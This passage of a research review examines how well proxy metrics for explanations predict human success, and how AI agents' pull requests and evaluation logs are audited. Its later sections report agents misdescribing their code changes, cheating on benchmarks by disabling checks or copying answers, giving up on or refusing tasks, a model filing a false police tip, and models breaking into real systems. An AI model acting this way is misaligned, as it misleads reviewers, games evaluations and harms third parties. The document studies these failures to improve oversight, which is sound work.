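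Guided Backpropagation, which mainly highlights edges, scored best on four of seven metrics, including deletion. But people estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM. Their estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME, which highlights whole segments of the image. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

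Three methods are too few for a correlation across methods, so Kares and colleagues also tested, within each method, whether better scores were associated with smaller errors. Of the 21 combinations of metric and method, five showed a significant link in the expected direction and seven in the opposite direction. Deletion and the share of the map's brightness inside the object's box were the only metrics whose significant links were all in the expected direction. For Grad-CAM, having an additional tenth of the map's brightness inside the box was associated with estimates about 1.4 points more accurate.

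However, the significance tests overstate the evidence. The analysis allowed for differences between participants, but everyone judged the same 12 classes. For a metric that varies only from class to class, the data are closer to 12 observations than to several hundred. A few unusually easy classes could make the metric appear linked to human performance in either direction.

### Setting the proxy by hand

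Heat-map methods differ in more than faithfulness, for example in how cluttered they look. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided these other differences by building explanations with known levels of correctness. They simulated an AI that sorted line charts into two classes based on one stretch of each line. The explanation highlighted a stretch that overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Two hundred people, each assigned to one level, practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. The charts had no everyday meaning, so participants couldn't rely on common sense.

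People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% faithfulness than at 100%. Accuracy didn't fall further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. This is the clearest evidence here that faithfulness can affect what people understand, because only faithfulness differed between the groups. The results also suggest that small gains on a faithfulness metric may make no noticeable difference to users.

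Baer and colleagues found that less correct explanations reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect explanations, only some people predicted well. Some of those who did still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

Developers have to estimate true correctness, which further weakens the correlation with human success. If a metric correlates at 0.5 with true correctness, and true correctness correlates at 0.5 with human success, the metric may correlate with human success at only 0.25. The higher-scoring of two explanations would then be the better one 58% of the time.

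### Giving people and a network the same fragments

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) gave the same task to people and to a neural network. They blacked out 95% of each of 60 photographs, leaving only the parts marked as most important by a heat map, by other people's eye movements, or by outlines that other people had drawn. The network's success on these fragments is a proxy much like the preserved-image tests for segmentation.

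The table shows results for photographs of objects and landscapes. In the second experiment, 24 people judged whether each fragment matched a label, such as "windmill" for a picture of a lighthouse. The network counted as right if the true class was among its top five guesses out of 365 classes.

| Source of the visible part | Objects: people's errors | Objects: network right | Landscapes: people's errors | Landscapes: network right |
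|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% | 15.0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2% | 80% | 10.4% | 15% |
| Eye tracking | 4.0% | 35% | 12.9% | 5% |

The proxy ranked the two heat-map methods the same way human performance did. XRAI was better for objects and Grad-CAM for landscapes, although the network's landscape results differed by only three images out of 20. But the network did much worse with eye-tracking fragments than with drawn ones, while people handled both well. Müller and colleagues suspect that the scattered blobs from eye tracking caused the network's poor results. A proxy that works for one type of explanation can therefore fail when the format changes.

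The network recognised no indoor scenes from 5% of the image. From about 25% upwards, it did best with XRAI, the method with which people made the most errors at 5%. The arbitrary choice of fragment size could therefore change which method scores best on the proxy.

### Studies that compare proxies with ratings

The next group of studies uses people's opinions as the human measure. A low correlation between the proxy and these ratings may mean that either the proxy or the ratings are bad, and a high correlation may mean only that the proxy measures plausibility.

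Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, studied explanations that describe which changes to the input would have changed the answer. For instance, a model might have classified a mushroom as edible instead of poisonous if its smell had been different. The 167 participants rated 85 such explanations on criteria such as how understandable, plausible and satisfying they were. The researchers compared the ratings with seven metrics, such as the number of features changed.

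Across all the explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with the overall rating, at 0.307. That metric compares how close the altered input is to known examples of its new class with how close it is to known examples of other classes. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value.

The correlations were weak overall but stronger within some datasets, and their direction varied. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity levels, several correlated positively, from 0.37 to 0.52, and for heart disease no correlation was significant. One metric, which measures how unrelated the changed features are, correlated negatively for mushrooms and positively for obesity. The researchers conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. However, the questionnaire ran from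 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so this conclusion is right only if they reversed the scale before computing the correlations. Whether or not they did, the correlations for mushrooms and obesity have opposite signs.

Combining metrics didn't help. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five types of statistical model, and tested the predictions on explanations not used to fit the models. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The best type of model averaged −0.47. In their detailed example, the best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33, and adding more metrics lowered the score.

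The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset. That was too few for complicated models to perform well, and the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It is good evidence against a strong universal metric, but it could have missed a modestly useful one.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, examined systems that answer questions and pick out sentences from Wikipedia as evidence. A public leaderboard ranks these systems by how closely their answers and evidence match human annotations. Seventy-five people rated ten real systems and five artificial ones, five per system. Most Kendall correlations between proxies and ratings were below 0.5, so those proxies would order fewer than 75% of pairs of systems as the raters did.

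The scores for the answers tracked people's ratings of whether the answers were correct, but the scores for the evidence did not match any particular human rating. An artificial system with perfect answers and exactly the annotated evidence ranked first on the proxy scores but only around the middle for usability. Annotators and users may want different things from evidence.

Schuff and colleagues also describe two earlier studies of written explanations. Kayser and colleagues tested 10 proxies on explanations of answers about images. The best had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with human ratings, which corresponds to ordering 60% of pairs correctly. Clinciu and colleagues tested 11 proxies on explanations of probability models, and the best reached 0.39, or 63% of pairs. Two kinds of human rating in that study correlated with each other at 0.82, or 81% of pairs.

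### Human proxies can mislead too

Asking people to predict a model's answer or to say which explanation they prefer is also a substitute for an audit. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both substitutes in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either pictures of four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

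In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people made the judgment themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's advice and both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Own decision: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
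| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task showed no difference in accuracy, but people making real decisions caught the AI's errors significantly more often with the pictures. Those people nevertheless preferred the less helpful explanation. People in the prediction task happened to prefer the more helpful one, but nobody could have known it was more helpful without the second experiment. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

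They think this happens because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it and accept the advice. This is a reason to be cautious about the prediction studies by Colin and colleagues, Kares and colleagues, and Baer and colleagues, since a heat map that helps people who study a model closely may not help a busy reviewer.

Even asking people to think aloud may change the result. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to talk through their real decisions, 8 preferred the pictures, as people had in the prediction task. Several of the observational studies described earlier relied on reviewers' comments, so the reviewers may have been more careful than usual.

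Opinions are sometimes a good proxy for performance. After the fragment experiments, Müller and colleagues asked 32 of the participants how well each fragment depicted its class, and the ratings closely followed the error rates. Raters could see the whole fragment and its correct label at a glance, so an explanation was unlikely to seem better than it was.

### Keeping a proxy valid

Schuff and colleagues recommend that developers validate a proxy by comparing it with human signals, such as task performance, completion times and ratings, and repeat the comparison periodically. They also recommend validating it separately for each group of users, because a score that works for students may not work for researchers. A new task has too few systems to test, so they allow a grace period in which developers have to assume that the proxy works.

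The advice to repeat the comparison is based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Over successive 12-month windows, the correlation between the leaderboard's main score and people's ratings fell from moderately positive to low and sometimes negative. Optimising for the score would produce this decline. But there were only ten real systems in total, so each window can include only a few, and the later systems may have been too similar for any score to distinguish. The decline is still a good reason to check other proxies, though it is weak evidence of how quickly they deteriorate.

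Schuff and colleagues also recommend reporting several scores without averaging them. They put a system in the top group unless some other system is at least as good on every score and better on one. This makes it harder to win by exploiting one metric, but the ranking may not separate good systems from bad. When they applied this method to their own human ratings, 8 of the 15 systems shared first place, including an artificial one that gave random answers with the correct evidence.

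### What should carry over to large outputs

None of the studies in this section used a diff, an agent log or a segmentation map. Their participants judged single labels or short answers, and could usually see everything relevant on one screen. The closest evidence on the report's three cases does not measure human performance. The commit message correlations are between metrics and ratings, and AuditBench compares standalone scores with a machine investigator's success.

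How well a proxy predicts human performance should also depend on the task when outputs are large. The relationship between the two changed direction between mushrooms and obesity levels, and went from near-perfect to weak between husky photographs and leaves. Street scenes and tumour scans differ at least as much, so a metric validated on one would need a new check on the other. The gap between people's opinions of explanations and their performance with them should also persist, and will probably grow, because someone rating a summary of a 13-million-token log can't see what the summary has left out.

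The correlations may not be as weak for large outputs. People can recognise a windmill in an ordinary photograph without help, so the quality of a heat map makes little difference. When Baer and colleagues removed that advantage, the correctness of the explanation had a measurable effect. Reviewers of large outputs also depend on the explanation, so a proxy that measures its quality well could predict their success better than these studies suggest.

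Most of the proxies here also measure whether an explanation reflects a model's reasons. When the explanation describes a diff or a log, a developer can instead measure whether its statements are true and whether they cover the important changes. In the study by Schuff and colleagues, only the answer scores, which compare contents with a known standard, matched human judgment. This is encouraging, but somebody still has to decide which changes are important.

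Unlike the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, these experiments did not measure how an explanation steers a reviewer's attention. A metric that counts true statements could score a description that leads reviewers to the faulty file the same as one that leads them elsewhere.

A conventional validation would need about 20 explanation methods, each with its own group of reviewers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 across methods. With eight reviewers per group, that would take 160 skilled people. Varying one explanation by hand would take far fewer. Researchers could plant faults in a diff, write an accurate description of it, and make three shorter versions by removing 15%, 30% or 45% of the statements. They would then count the faults that reviewers find with each version. Four groups, one for each version including the full description, would be enough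 to learn whether omissions of that size affect auditing success, and whether a coverage metric falls when auditing success does.

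## Observations from coding platforms and agent evaluations

Faults on coding platforms and in the logs of agent evaluations occur naturally, whereas experimenters who plant faults decide their number and form. But nobody has a complete list of the natural faults, so researchers have to look for them with the same proxies, samples and judges whose accuracy is in question.

### Pull requests whose descriptions don't match the code

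Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on popular GitHub projects. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines three signals:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. File types measures whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, were changed. Task type measures whether the description's wording fits the request's label, such as "bug fix". Gong and colleagues counted requests that scored below 0.61 as inconsistent, which flagged 406 of them, or 1.7%.

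Two of the researchers checked the score by labelling 600 requests by hand as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned. When only the misaligned requests were counted as faults, the score had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.55. These figures are consistent with 42 misaligned requests, of which the score flagged 23, and 8 false alarms. They may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on labelled data.

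Recall in the full collection is probably lower still. Flagged requests made up about 5% of the labelled sample but only 1.7% of the collection. If the unflagged requests in the sample were typical, the score caught about 300 misaligned descriptions in the whole collection and missed about 760. The second figure may be too high, because the researchers stratified the sample by score and may have included too many borderline cases.

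Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 misaligned or partly misaligned requests by type. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. In 22.0% it understated the scope of the change, and in 18.8% it was generic or placeholder text.

False claims appear twice as common as omissions, but the method is more likely to detect them. An otherwise perfect description scores 0.60, just under the threshold, if it fails completely on file types, but 0.70, which passes, if it fails completely on scope. Most descriptions that mention tests nobody wrote could fail on file types, whereas a description that leaves out half the change needs a second defect to be flagged. This bias affects the percentages because 374 of the 974 requests that people labelled were included because of their low scores.

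### What the rejections mean

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. There are simpler explanations for this gap than reviewers catching the false descriptions.

Many of the flagged requests seem to have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for leftover template phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer who finds a plan but no code will close the request, regardless of the description, because there is nothing to merge.

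One agent also accounts for most of the gap. GitHub Copilot opened 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and reviewers accepted only 8 of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for flagged requests and 83% for the rest, so the gap shrinks from 52 points to about 20. The link between flagging and acceptance was still significant in a regression that controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But the regression didn't control for code quality, and an agent that has trouble with a task may well produce both bad code and a bad description of it.

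Flagged requests received fewer reviews on average (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64). The differences are small, but they provide no evidence that reviewers read flagged requests more closely. Reviewers who caught false descriptions would probably have commented on them.

Flagged requests that were eventually merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 hours for other merged requests. Gong and colleagues describe the extra 40 hours as wasted, although this is time spent waiting, not reviewing. A few extreme cases also seem to raise the average, since the 112 of 115 merged flagged requests in the paper's breakdown by agent took only about 34 hours on average.

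The 115 acceptances are just as hard to interpret. Reviewers may have missed the false description, or noticed it and accepted sound code anyway, or the score may have been wrong. Counting how many comments on the rejected requests mention a mismatch would be an easy first step towards finding out.

### Other proxies, other verdicts

Two other studies used the same public dataset of agents' pull requests and came to more favourable conclusions. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. Descriptions and diffs shared few words, but their embeddings were very similar, and slightly more similar for agents than for people. Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that agents' descriptions are generally consistent with their code.

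Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, separated the descriptions of whole requests from the messages attached to each commit (a saved step within a request). Agents did better than people on commit messages but slightly worse on descriptions of whole requests. They conclude that agents are precise about details but struggle to combine several commits into one summary.

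The table sets these results beside those of Gong and colleagues, who also tried an embedding model.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three-part score | Description with the size, file types and task type of the change | 1.7% of agents' requests inconsistent |
| Qwen3 embeddings | Description with the change | 60.0% of agents' requests inconsistent |
| Both of the above together | Flags only requests that both methods flag | 1.4% of agents' requests inconsistent |
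| CodeBERT embeddings | Description with the diff, merged requests only | Average similarity 0.94 for agents, 0.93 for people |
| GistEmbed embeddings | Description with the commit messages | Median similarity 0.86 for agents, 0.88 for people |
| GistEmbed embeddings | Commit message with one that a model wrote from the diff | Median similarity 0.72 for agents, 0.68 for people |

The rows of the table differ on whether agents' descriptions are almost always consistent, mostly inconsistent, slightly better than people's or slightly worse. Hand labels resolve the conflict between the first two results. On the 600 labelled requests, the Qwen3 method had a precision of 0.083, only slightly better than the 0.07 expected from flagging requests at random, since 7% of them were misaligned.

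CodeBERT's high similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The lowest score among the 24,014 requests from agents was 0.72, and half of the scores fell between 0.91 and 0.96. If a description paired with the diff from another request also scored 0.9, an average of 0.94 would be little evidence that descriptions match their own diffs. Ogenrwot and Businge don't report such a comparison. Their selection also removed the worst cases. They kept only merged requests, which would exclude 72% of the requests Gong and colleagues flagged, and they dropped agents' requests without any patch text. Ogenrwot and Businge also note that similarity doesn't measure whether reviewers understand a change.

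The scores for whole requests have a different weakness, because they compare the description with the agent's own commit messages and never with the code. An agent that writes "add tests" in both places without adding any tests would score well. They are also a poor test of summarising, since the median request from an agent contained only one commit, against two for people. With a single commit there is nothing to combine, and a full description may score lower than one that repeats the commit message.

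Pham and Ghaleb also looked for features that predict a good description, and found that the length of the commit messages mattered most. Part of this link may come from their definition of a good description as one similar to the commit messages, because a longer message gives the description more text to resemble.

### Faulty tests in an airline evaluation

Agent evaluations usually summarize each log as a pass or a fail. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines what this summary leaves out. It uses τ-Bench Airline, a test with 50 tasks in which an agent handles a simulated airline customer. The agent must look up and change bookings in a database while following a written policy.

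The usual score, pass^5, is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times in a row. This is a strict measure, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of five successes.

Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed relatively more often. Language models read the failed logs along with the policy and the expected answer, and judged whether the agent deserved to fail. The researchers checked each task by hand and found that 25 of the 50 were faulty. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one of the last eight, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

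When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, average pass^5 across 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that agents had scored 1.6% on the faulty half. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have blamed the agents for failures that the faulty tasks had caused.

The corrected figure may be too high, however, because the judges looked only for undeserved failures and had instructions to skip any run that had passed. A task that accepted wrong answers would have stayed in the test and kept raising the score.

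The logs also showed a difference between agents that the scores did not. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for something the airline's policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often.

The automated judges helped narrow the search, but they flagged too many tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Compared with the manual check, they had high recall (0.92 and 0.96) but lower precision (0.66 and 0.73). The recall figures may be too high because the manual check came after the automated one, so the researchers were more likely to recognise faults that a judge had already flagged.

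Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what a search is for before designing it. If an evaluator is looking for a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, people can easily check every alarm by hand. False alarms are then acceptable, and the automated search should be designed to miss as little as possible. An evaluator who wants to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, or what it leads to, needs to consider both false alarms and missed cases.

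### Passes that agents didn't earn, and failures to try

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) how it searched its old evaluation logs for cases where models had succeeded by cheating. Three language models read each log, along with the task's result, its intended solution and a rubric of known ways to cheat. They rated their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10 and cited the supporting messages. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

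Hamin and Edelman report the share of logs in which agents reached the solution by cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, agents used answers they found online in 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix old bugs in real software, they took the solution from a newer version of the code in 0.1% of logs and got past the tests by means such as disabling a check in 0.2%. The share was highest, at 4.8%, on an internal version of CVE-Bench. Agents were supposed to exploit a particular security flaw, but some crashed the server by flooding it with data instead.

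The rates behind these averages varied widely between models. Of the five models tested on SWE-bench, CAISI found that only o4-mini gamed the tests, in five cases (1% of its tasks). On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same loopholes in the same few tasks. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For instance, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, but none succeeded. The published percentages are therefore a poor measure of how readily these models try to cheat.

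Hamin and Edelman call their percentages lower bounds. Checking every hit by hand removes false alarms, but it can't reveal the cases that all three reviewing models missed. NIST also gave the reviewing models the intended solution and found that this made them more reliable at spotting shortcuts. Audits of real work often can't do this, because a company that asks an agent for new software has no such solution to provide.

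An agent can also fail for reasons other than a lack of ability, such as refusing a task or giving up early, but a pass rate doesn't distinguish between them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran agents based on nine models on 71 hacking tasks and collected 6,390 logs, many as long as a novel. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that one agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several agents gave up easily. In about 30% of their messages on difficult tasks, they said in effect that they couldn't solve the task with the information provided. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn.

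None of these searches was fully automatic. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises evaluators to read at least a few logs themselves before they write any automated scanner, because a scanner searches only for what its designer has thought of. It also advises them to check some of the scanner's results against known correct answers.

### A timeline of one very long run

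To run searches like these, a reviewer needs a question, such as whether the agent cheated, but may not know what to ask about a 13-million-token log. Transect, the timeline tool introduced at the start, is meant for this situation, and Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate it on a single run.

An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 received a research brief drawn from an unpublished paper. The agent had to find a way to detect when a change in incoming data would make a particular kind of model less accurate, then write a paper about it. The main agent launched 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the tokens. A human operator sent 57 messages to help with practical problems.

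Transect combines recorded facts with labels supplied by language models. Simple programs extract the facts, such as the operator's messages, the launch of each sub-agent and the number of tokens used. In this case, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs with an activity, such as debugging or writing up. Merging neighbouring outputs with the same label produced 129 phases. A reviewer can click on any phase or event to read the part of the log behind it.

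In the timeline, the agent first spends a long stretch setting up tools and permissions. It then alternates between building benchmarks, evaluating models and trying to disprove its own results. It ends with repeated rounds of writing and self-review, which used about three quarters of the tokens. Only two of the 580 outputs are labelled "hypothesising", and both concern a method the agent had already proposed.

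That could mean the agent did little original thinking, or that the labelling missed it. Each output received only one label, so an idea that came up during debugging would count as debugging. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. The judge labelled every output five times and chose the same label each time for 82% of them, but the researchers stress that consistent labels can still be wrong. The judge was also the same model as the agent, so the two may share blind spots.

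The timeline itself has a larger omission, because its activity labels cover only the main agent's outputs, while sub-agents wrote nearly nine tenths of the text. Transect labels each sub-agent by what the main agent asked it to do, which may differ from what it did. If a sub-agent told to check citations invented some instead, Transect would still label it a citation checker.

Recorded facts can partly fill this gap. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the finished paper's 46 references in three public registries and couldn't confirm 18 of them, compared with 4 of 69 in the human-written paper. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference, but the reviewer now has 18 specific items to check. The links to the log similarly direct the reviewer to a sub-agent that opened a critical review of the draft with instructions to address nine findings. The timeline can show that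 the sub-agent opened the file, but the reviewer has to read the later edits to learn whether it fixed anything.

Putting several kinds of information on one timeline also makes it easy to see patterns that aren't there. For example, a new phase began within three steps after 18 of the operator's 57 messages. About half the messages would have been followed that soon by a new phase if the 129 phases had begun at random points in the run, so the figure doesn't show that the messages changed the agent's course. Pilditch and colleagues present it as a coincidence in time, not an effect.

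According to the paper, the case study does not firmly establish how good the agent is at research, whether the labels are valid, or what effect the operator's messages had. That would take repeated runs on several tasks and independent labels from experts. No reviewers searched for known errors either, so the case study provides no evidence on how well auditing works. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same log and a language model to search it, but giving only one group the timeline.

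### Recorded in July, reported in October

A complete log is useful only if someone looks in the right place in time. In an automated test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Its instructions ruled out actions such as logging in or buying things, but not submitting forms.

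The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this type of incident among four kinds of unintended action and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

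In an earlier case, a recorded incident went unnoticed because its log was left out of the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns models that broke into real systems during security tests, because a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 logs in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing logs for an outside evaluator, the company found more logs that should have been included, and these contained a fourth incident, from January.

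A more accurate judge would not have helped, because nobody had given it the relevant logs. Financial auditors looking for missing sales face the same limit, since they can only find what is in the records they start from. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million logs. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million logs, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

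### Estimating what nobody found

These studies provide fault rates, which experiments with planted faults can't. The rates range from 0.1% of logs for one kind of cheating to half of the tasks in an airline test, but they include only the faults that somebody found.

The overlap between two independent searches of the same material can be used to estimate how many faults both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking and releasing one catch and checking how many animals in the next catch have marks. Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty airline tasks, and learned only after finishing their analysis that a team at Amazon had already looked for faults in the same set. Amazon's team had flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of those 25. If the searches were independent and all faults were equally easy to find, Amazon's team found 20/25, or 80%, of the faulty tasks, which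 would put the total at 24/0.8 = 30. The teams found 29 between them, so they would have missed only about one.

This method can be tested on the pull requests because people labelled all 600 in the sample. The published precision and recall figures imply that the three-part score found 23 misaligned requests and the embedding method found 33, with 19 found by both. The formula gives 23 × 33 / 19, or about 40, close to the 42 that people found.

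The formula worked well there partly because the embedding method flagged requests almost at random, so its hits were nearly independent of the other score's. But this also meant that a reader would have had to go through roughly 400 flagged requests to find the 33. More useful searches tend to find the same conspicuous faults, which makes the formula's total too low. Both airline teams may have overlooked tasks that accepted wrong answers, in which case the true number of faulty tasks could be well above 30.

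Anthropic's wider search found all four incidents the company already knew about, which is a weaker check of the same kind. Even if those four were a random sample of all such incidents, a search that finds only half of them would find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what the four looked like. Planting a few dozen made-up incidents of different kinds among the 481 million logs would have given a better estimate of what the search misses, at least for incidents of those kinds.
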